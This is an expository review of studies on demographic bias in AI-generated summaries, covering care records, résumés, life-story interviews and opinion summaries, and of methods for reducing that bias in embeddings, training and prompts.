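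### Separating the effect of a name from random variation

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,073 artificial résumés under names typical of men and women from four racial groups. They ran every version twice, a control that news studies had lacked, so that they could compare the effect of changing the name with the effect of rerunning the model. The experiment produced 982,656 summaries, each with three factual sentences and a fourth on how well the applicant suited a job.

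The factual sentences hardly changed with the name, and the average tone of the summaries differed between groups by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The fourth sentence varied more. Nghiem and colleagues scored its subjectivity and how much initiative it attributed to the applicant, and counted a shift as large if only 5% of reruns produced a bigger one. In the three open-weight models (Llama, Gemma and Qwen), changing the name caused large shifts more often than rerunning did. Changing the name made little difference in GPT-4o-mini.

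The differences in wording can be subtle. In summarising one application for a chief executive's job, Llama referred to "the ability to direct staff" when the applicant had an Asian woman's name and "staff management" when the applicant had a Black man's name. The second phrase sounds more like something the applicant had already done.

However, 72% to 88% of the summaries that changed a lot with a new name also changed a lot when the model ran again with the same name. Names therefore mostly affected summaries that were already unstable. A tester who compared only the summaries for the two names would have blamed the name for much of this random variation.

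Nghiem and colleagues also had two models score the applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10. When GPT-4o-mini was given only the fourth sentence of summaries written by Gemma, no racial or gender group scored significantly higher on average. But the scores for the eight versions of one application differed by at least two points in 14.0% of cases, compared with 5.4% when the model was given the résumé itself. The figure was 5.9% with the full summary, so including the facts removed most of the increase.

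Some of that spread would presumably appear even if all eight runs used the same name. Even so, the result shows a weakness in tests that compare group averages, such as the inclusion score. If a name change helps some women and harms others by the same amount, the averages stay equal and hide the effect on individual applicants.

### Choosing what to swap

When a tester changes names, pronouns and titles together, the result can't show which of them mattered. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of how models prioritise emergency patients, separates them. In one version "Keisha, 59-year-old female" becomes "Keisha, 59-year-old male", and in another Keisha becomes Aaliyah, also a Black woman's name. The second change gives an idea of how much a new name alone affects the result when the group stays the same. The study leaves out cases where a swap would be implausible, such as pregnancy or prostate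 complaints.

Some documents make no sense with the identities swapped, such as a Black man's account of growing up under racism. Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, studied 154 interviews in which Black and white Americans described the chapters of their lives. They left the interviews unchanged and had models summarise each one with and without a statement of the speaker's race and gender in the prompt. They measured how often each theme, such as resilience, appeared in the two sets of summaries.

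This design keeps the speaker's identity accurate and the interview intact. Subbiah and colleagues found racial and gender bias, including stereotypes against men who express emotion. But many interviews reveal the speaker's race or gender anyway, so the comparison measures only the effect of stating it explicitly and would miss a bias present in both versions. For example, one summary attributed a "hatred for white people" to a Black interviewee who had described having few positive experiences with them. Psychology researchers who knew the interviews also read some of them in full and judged the summaries.

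### Equal representation or faithfulness

Under the identity-swap test, a summariser should follow its source and add no bias of its own. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models on many tasks, instead counts a model as unbiased if its output mentions all groups equally often. The worst possible score is 0.5 with two genders and two-thirds with three racial groups.

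On ordinary news, this standard conflicts with faithfulness. If 74% of the gendered words in the articles are male, a summariser that keeps that proportion is 0.24 away from an even split. To score 0, it would have to leave out men who were central to a story or add women who were not. A summary of a men's football match would have to misrepresent the match to meet the standard. In Steen and Markert's mixed articles, where half the people are women, the two standards require almost the same thing.

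There is still a case for equal representation, because a faithful summary repeats any neglect of women in the article, perhaps to more readers than the article had. Counterfactual fairness in its full form can also support equal representation. According to Kusner and colleagues, a system is certain to satisfy it if the system uses only information that a person's group does not influence. If reporters give women less space for being women, then gender influences prominence in the article, and a summariser that mentions the most prominent people could be unfair.

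Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness is essentially equivalent to demographic parity, which requires each group to receive an outcome at the same rate. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects this. A swap test does not depend on which paper is right, because it keeps everyone as prominent as they were in the original article.

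The conflict is less severe when the source is a collection of people's own words. In *EquiSumm*, Wanjari, Kamal and colleagues (2026) argue that summaries of tweets about a news event can be biased if the method ignores the gender aspect of the opinions, and their method takes it into account. But fair representation can mean different things. If men wrote 70 of 100 tweets, a ten-tweet summary that kept the source's proportions would include seven by men, while one that represented men and women equally would include five.

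Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, require summaries to be equally accurate for all speakers, whatever their party, language or place in the debate, because each speaker in a parliament has a claim to an accurate hearing. They had five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, summarise 50 European Parliament debates. Another model then tried to reconstruct what each speaker had said from the summary alone, and the researchers compared the result with the original speech. The comparison reveals when a summary names a speaker but gives them someone else's opinion, an error that Steen and Markert's inclusion score would miss.

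Cunningham and colleagues found that the summaries often neglected speakers in the middle of a debate and represented left-of-centre parties more accurately than others. Speakers of languages other than English also fared worse. An instruction to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on the bias against those in the middle. Because the study compared real speakers rather than swapping their identities, part of the gap between parties could come from differences in how their members speak. To test that, a researcher could keep each speech the same and change only the party label.

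## What summaries of personal records leave out or soften

A summariser of care or medical records selects which facts about a person to keep and how strongly to word them. It rarely has to select which people to mention, as it may with a news story, because a record is usually about one person, who will appear in almost any summary. An official may use the summary to decide what help that person gets.

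### A test on care records from London

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) ran an identity-swap test on real records from a London local authority, whose social workers wrote "pen portraits" of older people's care needs between 2010 and 2020. Of 3,046 people, 2,030 had a portrait of at least 200 words. Rickman removed near-duplicates and portraits of more than 500 words, which were too long for the available hardware. Rickman also removed portraits that would not describe a comparable situation if the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence.

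Llama 3, a general model from Meta, produced two versions of each portrait: one with the spelling and punctuation corrected, and another with the gender also reversed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Rickman discarded any pair whose sentences differed in more than gendered words. This left 617 portraits, 361 originally about women and 256 about men. The people described had an average age of 82.5.

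Four models then summarised both versions of every portrait. BART and T5 date from 2019, while Gemma and Llama 3 are small open models that Google and Meta released in 2024. Each model ran at six length settings, from a maximum of 50 tokens to no limit. This produced 29,616 summaries (617 × 2 × 4 × 6), or 14,808 pairs. A press release from the London School of Economics (LSE), where Rickman works, *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), gives the figure as 29,616 pairs. That is double the true number, because the figure in the published paper counts individual summaries.

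Rickman compared how often certain words appeared in summaries about men and women. The male and female versions of each portrait used the same health terms equally often, so any difference in the summaries had to come from the summariser or from chance.

### What Gemma wrote about women and men

Gemma showed the largest differences. Every difference in the table is statistically significant, even after Rickman adjusted for the number of tests.

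| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "able" | 689 | 848 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

One pair of Gemma's summaries comes from the same record of an 84-year-old who lives alone, but one describes a man and the other a woman. In the first, the man has a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". In the second, the woman, "despite her limitations", is "independent and able to maintain her personal care". A manager deciding which person to visit first would probably choose the man.

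The word "text" is common in the women's summaries because Gemma often began them by describing the document. It would write "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs" about a woman, but "Mr Smith has care needs" about a man. Describing the document this way can name a topic without giving any of the facts. In one pair, the man's summary includes a serious fall and a broken bone in the neck, while the woman's omits both and mentions only her "current situation and her healthcare needs". In another, the man's summary lists "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's refers only to "subsequent health complications", which is too vague to act on.

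Gemma's overall use of health terms differed much less between men and women than these examples suggest. It used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men. "Unable" appeared about ten times per hundred summaries of men and seven or eight times per hundred of women. Gemma used "disabled" only 19 times in 7,404 summaries, 18 of them for men. Since it summarised each version of a record six times, those 18 uses could come from just a few people.

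Gemma also used "able" more often for men, so the men's summaries contained more plain statements about what a person could or could not do. This fits Rickman's description of the language about men as more direct. It is weaker support for the idea that Gemma always makes women sound healthier, although the differences in health terms do tend to support that idea.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure. It used 13,696 physical health terms for women and 13,618 for men, and it used no single word significantly more often for one gender than the other. A model with general pretraining can evidently summarise these records without the gender differences found in Gemma's summaries.

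The older models differed in other ways. BART used "disable" and its other forms 18 times for women and never for men, the opposite of Gemma's pattern. It used "emotional" 33 times for women and six times for men, but "anxious" once for women and 30 times for men. In one pair of summaries, BART gave the man and woman the same sentence about not wanting support, then added only for the woman that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs". BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men, a difference that could be due to chance. Rickman points out that even one such sentence could influence a care professional.

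The models' biases differ in direction, so a single stereotype shared by all pretraining text cannot explain the results. Rickman examined only the summaries, so the study cannot show whether the patterns in Gemma's summaries came from pretraining or from later training.

### Omission or invention

If a man's summary mentions dementia and the woman's doesn't, the model may have left the diagnosis out for her or made it up for him. To find out which, Rickman searched every summary for 54 medical terms and checked whether each one that appeared was also in the source. The 29,616 summaries gave 1,599,264 opportunities for an invented diagnosis, and Rickman found 18 of them, 11 about women and seven about men.

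Gemma alone used 674 more physical health terms for men than for women, so 18 inventions across all four models could explain very little of the gap. Rickman concludes that the gap arises mainly because the summaries of women leave out specific problems.

The figure of 1.6 million makes invented diagnoses look rarer than they were, since most of the 54 terms were irrelevant to any given summary. A more useful figure is one invented diagnosis per 1,645 summaries, which is still rare. However, the search covered only diagnoses, so it would not have caught a false statement that someone was independent, refused care or made unwise decisions.

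### Sentiment tools with a bias of their own

Rickman also compared the tone of the summaries, using three programs that score how positive or negative a sentence is. Rickman first tested the programs on the original portraits. The male and female versions described identical needs, so a fair program should have given both the same score.

Two of the programs passed: SiEBERT, trained on reviews and social media posts, and Regard, designed to measure bias against social groups. The third, built on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, did not. The appendices to Rickman's working paper, an earlier version of the study, show that it scored sentences about men roughly 0.007 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap is tiny but far too consistent to be chance, and Rickman dropped the program.

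With that program, a summariser that copied every portrait word for word would have seemed to write more negatively about men. This matters because the real effects were small. By Regard's scores, Gemma's summaries of women were also about 0.007 more positive than those of men, and a biased tool could have produced a difference of that size even if the summariser added no bias.

The two remaining programs, Regard and SiEBERT, hardly agreed, with a correlation of 0.09 between their scores. Regard rated longer summaries as more positive, while SiEBERT rated them as more negative. For BART's summaries, their scores showed gender differences in opposite directions.

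SiEBERT and Regard both rated Gemma's summaries as more positive about women than about men. Rickman repeated the analysis on 1,000 random resamplings of the records, and the difference was significant in all 1,000 with SiEBERT and in 962 with Regard. For Llama 3, it was significant in only 40 and 32, slightly fewer than the 50 expected by chance.

A more positive tone is no advantage in a care record, because a negative-sounding list of illnesses and things a person can't do may be what gets them help. A developer who looked only at tone might therefore conclude that Gemma was unfair to men. The word counts and paired examples are much easier to interpret than tone, and Rickman relies mostly on them.

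### How far the results reach

The models ran with their usual randomness, and Rickman's study, unlike the later résumé study by Nghiem and colleagues, did not compare the effect of changing gender with the effect of rerunning the model. A second summary of the man who broke his neck might also have left out the fracture. Randomness should mostly average out over thousands of summaries. When summarising about 400 invented case notes, Gemma again used more health terms for men, and Llama 3 again showed no significant difference. The overall pattern is therefore much better supported than any single pair of summaries.

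The records were also easier to summarise than most because they were short and Llama 3 had tidied them. A full care record can cover decades and contain abbreviations and mistakes. Llama 3 was also the only model to summarise text it had prepared itself, which might have helped it. Rickman sees no strong reason why longer records would change the gendered language, but the study did not test them, and they would force a summariser to leave out far more.

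The study also did not measure the care anyone received, so harm to women's care remains a plausible prediction. Rickman expects summaries to be most useful when a worker or manager doesn't know the case, which is also when a misleading summary could do the most damage. An in-person visit should correct some false impressions, but Rickman thinks it is optimistic to expect it to correct them all.

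The wording of a record can affect later decisions, at least when a model makes them. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an audit of AI in emergency departments in which stigmatising language moved the models towards less aggressive treatment, and more of this language had a larger effect. The audit changed the language in the models' input, so it does not show that milder differences in a summariser's wording would matter as much.

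According to LSE, more than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, but it is unclear which models they use. Gemma has also changed since the test. Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care* includes Google's response that the model was by then in its third generation. Someone would have to repeat the test to find out whether a newer version is better or worse.

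### Newer tools for clinical notes

Some developers have adopted Rickman's method. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes software that writes artificial hospital notes, swaps the patient's gender and uses other language models to look for differences between the discharge summaries. Artificial notes avoid the privacy problems of real ones. But the models that compare the summaries could also be biased, so they need the same check that revealed the problem with the DistilBERT program.

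Many hospitals and clinics now use "ambient scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 66,297 sections of AI-drafted notes with the versions that clinicians finalised. It found at least one word from a list of stigmatising terms in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final versions. Clinicians added such terms more often than they removed them, so a stigmatising term in a finished record may have come from the clinician rather than the model. The figures cover all patients together, so they cannot show whether the drafts treated any group worse.

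An AI scribe can also treat groups differently before it summarises anything. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* cites research in which speech recognition made twice as many errors for Black speakers, and cases in which AI notes left out symptoms that were important for safety. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, researchers simulated consultations in English and Spanish and found that the scribes carried interpreters' mistakes into the notes. If the transcript is wrong, an accurate summary of it will still misrepresent the patient, and a reviewer who compares the two will not find the error.

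*Beyond Time Saved* notes that published evaluations of AI scribes have mainly covered English-speaking patients in straightforward appointments. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found that current approaches to ethics and evaluation in British social work were "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*.

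Gemma's summaries show that bias can still matter when a model only condenses what someone has written. Some clinicians and researchers doubt that the usual warnings about bias apply to this task. *Response to Sun and Colleagues* examines four common examples of bias in medical AI, such as poorer recognition of skin lesions on darker skin. The objection is fair to those examples, since three do not involve generative AI and none is about writing or summarising notes.

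Summaries of other medical documents have this problem too. *LLMs Do Not See Age* (2025) found age-related disparities when models summarised medical research, although it leaves the causes largely unexplored.

### A study with the Dutch benefits agency

Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, found almost no bias in summaries. They worked with UWV, the Dutch government agency for employment and social security, but adapted 70 model-written requests rather than using its clients' files. The requests, which averaged 120 words, were for things such as a mortgage, a visa or welfare payments, and each gave arguments for and against approval.

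They varied the applicant's age (25, 45 or 65), gender and background (Dutch, Turkish, Moroccan, European-American, African-American or Mexican). Some versions stated the gender and background, while others only implied them with a name. They gave the requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in English and Dutch, with several instructions. There were 151,200 prompts for a decision and 176,400 for a summary.

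To test the summaries, Huijzer and Chen hid the words that revealed the applicant's group and had the model approve or reject the request from what was left. If a summary had dropped an older applicant's best arguments, the probability of approval should have fallen. They also compared the summaries' tone, length and overlap with the source.

Only one of 64 comparisons between groups was statistically significant, a slight advantage for 25-year-olds in GPT-3.5's English summaries. At the usual threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce about three significant results. Tone, length and overlap also hardly differed between groups. But the summaries were more neutral in tone than the requests, so the models softened the text for everyone, and an identity-swap test cannot detect a loss that affects all groups equally.

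When the models decided on the original requests, they showed bias, generally in favour of women, younger people and African-American applicants. The largest gap was in GPT-4o's answers to Dutch requests that stated the applicant's background. African-American applicants were 3.7 percentage points more likely than European-American ones to get a "yes" across all 70 requests, and 19.5 points more likely in the ten where the answer was not almost certain.

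Huijzer and Chen also tried to reduce the bias by changing the model's instructions. The most effective instructions were to ignore demographics, act as an unbiased expert and follow a set of steps. In decisions, this narrowed the gap between the most and least favoured groups by about 27% on average. Huijzer and Chen did not report the effect on summaries, where there was little bias to reduce.

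Their main test is in one way more relevant to people's lives than Rickman's word counts, because it measures whether a summary would change a decision. A difference between "unable to" and "requires assistance with" might not change one. But the same model wrote the summary and made the decision, which was a yes or no to a single request. A social worker who decides how urgent a case is, or how many hours of care someone needs, could respond to smaller differences.

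### Life stories

The interviews that Subbiah and colleagues studied are closer to a long personal record. The speakers' accounts of their life chapters averaged about 3,000 words. The data were too sensitive to send to a commercial model, so three small open models (two versions of Llama and one of Qwen) summarised each interview five times.

The clearest evidence of bias comes from adding the speaker's race and gender to the prompt, because the interview stays the same. When the prompt identified the speaker as a Black man, all three models listed self-awareness or personal growth among his core values less often. One Llama model listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. Subbiah and colleagues note that many of the differences were small and that the models may still be good enough for some purposes.

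Three psychology researchers (a doctoral student and two undergraduates) read eight of the interviews in full and judged the summaries. Depending on the model, they found gender stereotypes in 25% to 33% of summaries of men's stories and 8% to 12% of summaries of women's stories. They found racial stereotypes in 8% to 21% of summaries of Black people's stories and in no summaries of white people's stories. There were two interviews for each combination of race and gender, so one unusual story could change these figures a lot. The judges also gave the same rating only 58% of the time.

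Reviewers described serious omissions in their written comments. Summaries of one interview consistently left out a brother's death. Another summary did not mention that a woman had been molested as a child, although she had discussed it in depth. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that safety training may have taught the models to avoid such subjects. One man had done well at school before family problems contributed to his addiction, but the summary dropped his early success and presented his whole life as revolving around addiction.

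These comments show that the models left out important events, but not that they did so more often for one group. Subbiah and colleagues also had the judges rate how complete the summaries were, but had to discard those ratings because the judges thought the summaries covered the whole interview, when the models had seen only the section on life chapters. After the researchers removed the comments affected by this mistake, the complaint about missing emotional events was still common.

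### Why records differ from news

Steen and Markert found that gender had almost no effect on which people news summaries mentioned. That result is compatible with Rickman's. If they had applied their inclusion score to the care records, Gemma would probably have done very well, since nearly every summary mentions Mr or Mrs Smith, but the score doesn't measure whether a summary leaves out a neck fracture. When they looked for any difference in wording, they found some in news summaries, though less in Llama 2's than in BART's.

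The type of document probably matters too. A news article usually opens with its main facts, but a pen portrait may list dementia, a fall, loneliness and a helpful daughter without ranking them, and a life story is even less orderly. The summariser has to select the important facts, which gives its learned associations more influence. People also write differently about illness, dependence and emotion in men and women, and these records often describe all three.

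This would also help explain the Dutch result. A 120-word request already sets out the arguments for and against, so a summary has little to leave out and a clear structure to follow. The choice of model must also matter, because Llama 3 summarised the same care records as Gemma and treated men and women alike.

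## Reducing bias in the model, the fine-tuning and the prompt

Using Llama 3 instead of Gemma would have avoided the gender differences that Rickman found in Gemma's summaries. But developers can't always change models, and may not know in advance which one is fairer. They can also try to reduce the bias in the system they have by altering its embeddings, pretraining text, fine-tuning or instructions.

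### Subtracting a gender direction

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) searched word2vec vectors built from Google News for pairs of words that differ in the same way as "she" and "he". The results included "queen" and "king", but also "nurse" and "surgeon".

Their method assumes that gender corresponds mainly to one direction among the vectors. To find it, they took ten pairs such as "woman" and "man", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and calculated the main direction that the differences had in common. If g is this direction, with a length of 1, then the part of a word's vector w that lies along it is (w · g) g. Neutralising a word removes that part:

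new w = (w − (w · g) g) / length of (w − (w · g) g)

The division makes the vector's length 1 again. In a two-dimensional example, g is (1, 0), "she" is (0.8, 0.6), "he" is (−0.8, 0.6) and "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8). "Nurse" has a cosine of 0.96 with "she" and 0 with "he". Since w · g is 0.6 for "nurse", the method subtracts (0.6, 0), which leaves (0, 0.8), and rescales this to (0, 1). "Nurse" now has a cosine of 0.6 with both pronouns.

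This works exactly in the example because "she" and "he" are mirror images. Real pairs are less symmetrical, so a second step makes them mirror images too, which leaves "babysit" as close to "grandfather" as to "grandmother". The step can also remove useful distinctions, since "grandfather" is also a verb for exempting something from a new rule and "grandmother" isn't.

Online workers in the United States judged 19% of the top 150 "she" and "he" pairs stereotyped before the change and 6% after it. Scores on three standard tests of the vectors' quality changed by less than half a point.

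In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued that the method mostly hides the bias. A real word2vec vector has 300 numbers, so removing one direction leaves 299 others, and "nurse" can still be close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words according to the original vectors and had a program sort the neutralised vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before neutralising. A classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original gender of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing.

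They found the same problem with a method that trains GloVe to store gender in one number of each vector, so that users can discard that number. The classifier was still 96.5% accurate without it.

These tests used the most strongly gendered words, and a more typical word may reveal less. A later program might not use the information that remains, but Gonen and Goldberg point out that it could, for example if it ranks job applicants and learns to favour one cluster of words. Neither team tested a summariser. When Steed and colleagues reduced the gender associations in RoBERTa, the bias in their finished classifiers barely changed.

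### Pretraining on nonsense

A more drastic approach is to pretrain a model without any human writing. Krishna and colleagues used random three-letter "words", which cannot carry stereotypes because they have no meaning. The model learned to perform 21 simple operations on them, such as copying a marked sentence or finding the largest number.

The table shows how many words the resulting summaries shared with human-written ones after fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 100 called ROUGE-1.

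| Summaries | No pretraining | Nonsense | Ordinary pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| News highlights (CNN/DM) | 9.9 | 35.2 | 39.4 |
| Basketball reports | 4.0 | 39.1 | 37.5 |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | 15.5 | 20.4 | 29.2 |
| Summaries of film reviews | 10.2 | 15.7 | 24.7 |

Pretraining on nonsense worked slightly better than pretraining on real text for basketball reports, but much worse for the two kinds of short summary. In another experiment, Krishna and colleagues changed two pretraining tasks so that the model no longer had to copy out text. Scores on news highlights fell from 28.6 to 7.2 with one task and from 34.5 to 10.2 with the other. This suggests that nonsense pretraining mainly teaches a model to copy, which may be why it helps less when a short summary has to put things in new words.

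A summariser that copies more may also make fewer false statements about people, so this approach could reduce bias in a second way, but Krishna and colleagues did not test for that. Their summarisers still learned from up to 10,000 real articles with summaries per dataset, and fine-tuning data can add its own biases, like the mostly male journalists' names that BART inserted. The method also does not help with the general models that people now use for summaries, because those models need real text to learn a language.

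### Penalising bias in the encoder and decoder

In *He is very intelligent, she is very beautiful?*, Garimella, Amarnath and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce bias in both the encoder and the decoder of a summariser. They used Liu and Lapata's design, which combines BERT as the encoder with a new decoder.

For the encoder, they continued BERT's pretraining with two added penalties. The first grows as BERT's probabilities for paired words such as "she" and "he" move apart:

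penalty = average over all pairs of |log(P(female word) / P(male word))|

The first penalty is zero when both words in every pair are equally likely. The second, a response to Gonen and Goldberg's criticism, does the same for clusters of stereotyped words, such as "delicate", "pink" and "nurse" on one side and "arrogant" and "bodyguard" on the other. The extra training took about five hours on one graphics processor.

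With news articles as the training text, BERT's average gender score on SEAT, the sentence version of WEAT, fell from 0.355 to 0.100. With Wikipedia articles, the two penalties together raised it from 0.355 to 0.422. The method worked less well for race, where the news version's score rose from 0.236 to 0.314. Garimella and colleagues note that word pairs, which in their case included "slave" and "manager", are a poor way to represent race.

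For the decoder, they added a third penalty during fine-tuning:

penalty = sum over all adjectives and adverbs of e^b × P(word)

b measures how unevenly a word appears near male and female words in the source articles. If an adjective is four times as common near female words, b is log 4 and the adjective's probability counts four times in the penalty. A balanced adjective has a b of 0 but still counts once, so the decoder can lower its penalty either by choosing more balanced descriptions or by describing people less.

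Garimella and colleagues measured bias in the summaries by calculating how unevenly adjectives and adverbs appeared near male and female words, with a score of 0 meaning perfect balance.

| Summariser | Gender bias, CNN/DM | ROUGE-1, CNN/DM | Gender bias, XSum | ROUGE-1, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder and decoder | 1.902 | 40.74 | 2.131 | 33.87 |
| Debiased encoder only | 1.833 | 40.15 | 2.123 | 33.34 |
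| Debiased encoder and decoder | 0.991 | 40.03 | 0.352 | 33.05 |

Debiasing the encoder reduced its intrinsic bias score by 72% but lowered the bias in the summaries by less than 4%. This agrees with Steed and colleagues' results for classifiers.

The decoder penalty had a much larger effect, but the bias score closely resembles the quantity that the decoder was trained to reduce. Successful training would therefore almost guarantee a lower score, whether or not readers would find the summaries fairer. The only human check concerned race. Online workers compared 21 pairs of summaries and rated the ordinary summary as more biased against African Americans in six of them, with little agreement among themselves.

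Debiasing may remove important facts from a summary. In one published example, the article is about two women who fled a brigade of the Islamic State group in Syria. The ordinary summary mentions that women received 40 lashes if they did not wear "proper Islamic dress", and the debiased summary leaves this out. Garimella and colleagues consider such details potentially offensive and say that the debiased summaries still convey the necessary information. But the lashings were in the article, and leaving them out hides how the group treated women. The debiased summary still scored higher on ROUGE-1, at 50.5 against 38.8. A single example cannot show that the penalty caused the omission, but a penalty on words that appear near "women" could easily have this effect.

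### Fine-tuning and the balance of opinions

Most research on fairer fine-tuning and prompting uses summaries of many people's opinions, such as tweets or product reviews. Bias in these summaries matters because a summary that favours positive reviews can mislead customers into a bad purchase, as *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) explains to its human raters.

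In this setting, fair representation means that each view has the same share of the summary as of the source. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, measure departures from this. With only two views, their formula simplifies to:

score = left-leaning share of the source − left-leaning share of the summary

A negative score means the summary gives the left too much space. If a quarter of the tweets lean left but half of the summary does, the score is −0.25.

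Nine versions of BART, T5 and GPT-2 summarised sets of 20 political tweets, and a classifier labelled each sentence of the summaries as left or right. Before any fine-tuning, the models were fairly balanced when the tweets were evenly split, with scores from 0.00 to −0.14. When three-quarters of the tweets leaned right, every model gave the left too much space, with scores from −0.20 to −0.35.

A tendency to give each side equal space could explain part of this result. A summariser that always did so would score −0.25 on those tweets, but it would also score +0.25 when three-quarters of the tweets leaned left. The models scored between −0.04 and 0.12 on mostly left-leaning tweets, so they did favour the left to some extent. The classifier may also have contributed, since its 92% accuracy was measured on tweets, not on sentences from summaries.

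Fine-tuning the models on summaries of tweets generally made them lean further left. The results for the smaller version of BART show how much the method matters:

| What the training changed | ROUGE-1 | Score, even split | Score, mostly left | Score, mostly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | −0.03 | 0.12 | −0.23 |
| The whole network | 32.0 | −0.26 | −0.11 | −0.46 |
| Adapters only | 31.9 | −0.05 | −0.01 | −0.11 |
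| Last decoder layer only | 29.8 | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.24 |

Adapters avoided most of the added bias with almost no loss of quality, and they also halved the rate of false nationalities in Ladhak and colleagues' experiment. But in the smallest T5 model, adapters did worse than training the whole network, scoring −0.35 on evenly split tweets compared with −0.19. The advantage for BART also depended on varied training data. When Huang and colleagues trained it only on tweets about COVID-19, it scored −0.21 with adapters and −0.12 with full fine-tuning. A developer who trains a small part of a model on a narrow set of examples could make it less fair.

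### Smaller models and pruned models

The 2024 study found no clear link between a model's size and its political bias. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) tested 13 newer models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each model summarised groups of news articles about the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The study's five measures covered, among other things, the balance between political views and the tone towards the people and organisations in the news.

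Medium-sized models, with about 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), did best overall in each model family, though no model did well on all five measures. The comparison relies partly on the area each model's scores cover on a five-axis chart, and that area depends on the scale and order of the axes. The results are good evidence that bigger models aren't automatically fairer, but weaker evidence that medium-sized ones are the best choice.

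Developers can also prune a trained model, removing some of its parameters so that it needs less computing power to run. In *Less Is More?*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) pruned three models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters and had them summarise political tweets and product reviews. Fairness generally declined as they removed more parameters, but summary quality sometimes did not, so a developer who checked only quality could miss the decline in fairness.

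Pruning programs use a small set of sample texts to decide which parameters to remove from a model. The choice of samples affected fairness less than the choice of program. Huang and colleagues therefore designed their own program, which removes parameters that respond weakly to the input but strongly affect the output. They hoped that some of these parameters would encode one-sided writing patterns.

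In one test with political tweets, pruning 40% of Llama 3's parameters with the new method improved its balance score by 0.17, but the same treatment worsened the score of TinyLlama, the smallest model, by 0.26. People who compared summaries from five pruning methods rated the new method's summaries fairest. It led the second-best method by 30 Elo points, which means people would be expected to prefer its summaries about 54% of the time. Huang and colleagues ran this comparison on a setup that had already done well in their automatic tests. They did not include the unpruned model, so the ratings cannot show whether pruning made the summaries fairer.

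### Asking the model to count

Changing the prompt is the only one of these remedies available to an ordinary user. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) prompts the model to work out how many of the texts express each view, such as "how many reviews out of 8 are positive", and then write a summary that reflects those numbers. The idea comes from the finding in psychology that people make fewer errors with frequencies such as "3 out of 10" than with abstract probabilities.

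The researchers tested five models from 2024 or earlier on 900 sets of reviews and 900 sets of political tweets. They report how far each summary's balance was from its source's, using the absolute value of the 2024 score multiplied by 100.

Adding "be fair with your output" to the prompt did little, moving GPT-4o-mini's score on reviews from 30.8 to 30.7 and GPT-4o's from 28.4 to 29.7. Counting helped more when the prompt also told the model to think step by step. Compared with the step-by-step instruction alone, adding counting lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on reviews from 30.2 to 25.9 and the larger Llama model's score on tweets from 38.4 to 33.0. Even in these cases, most of the imbalance remained. (The key to the results table labels decreases as regressions, which contradicts the text and is probably a mistake.)

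With the smaller Llama model, the score on reviews rose from 25.5 to 30.0. In one example, this model wrote the summary without counting first. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) also notes that small models may struggle with the counting step. The fairest summaries came from prompts that included the true numbers. This suggests that a developer who can label opinions reliably should count them separately and give the model the result.

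Prompts can also reduce one fault while causing another. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi tried four debiasing prompts on medium-sized models from three families. The effects on political balance varied by model, but in all three families the summaries mentioned fewer of the people, places and organisations in the articles. The tone towards those still mentioned hardly changed. Huijzer and Chen reported the effect of their instructions only for decisions.

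### Changing the order of the texts

A summariser given many texts at once may favour those that come first. *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization* (Olabisi and Agrawal, 2024) tested this with 25 sets of 90 tweets, divided equally among African-American English, Hispanic-aligned language and White-aligned language. Olabisi and Agrawal measured how similar each summary was to each group's tweets, and defined the fairness gap as the difference between the highest and lowest similarity.

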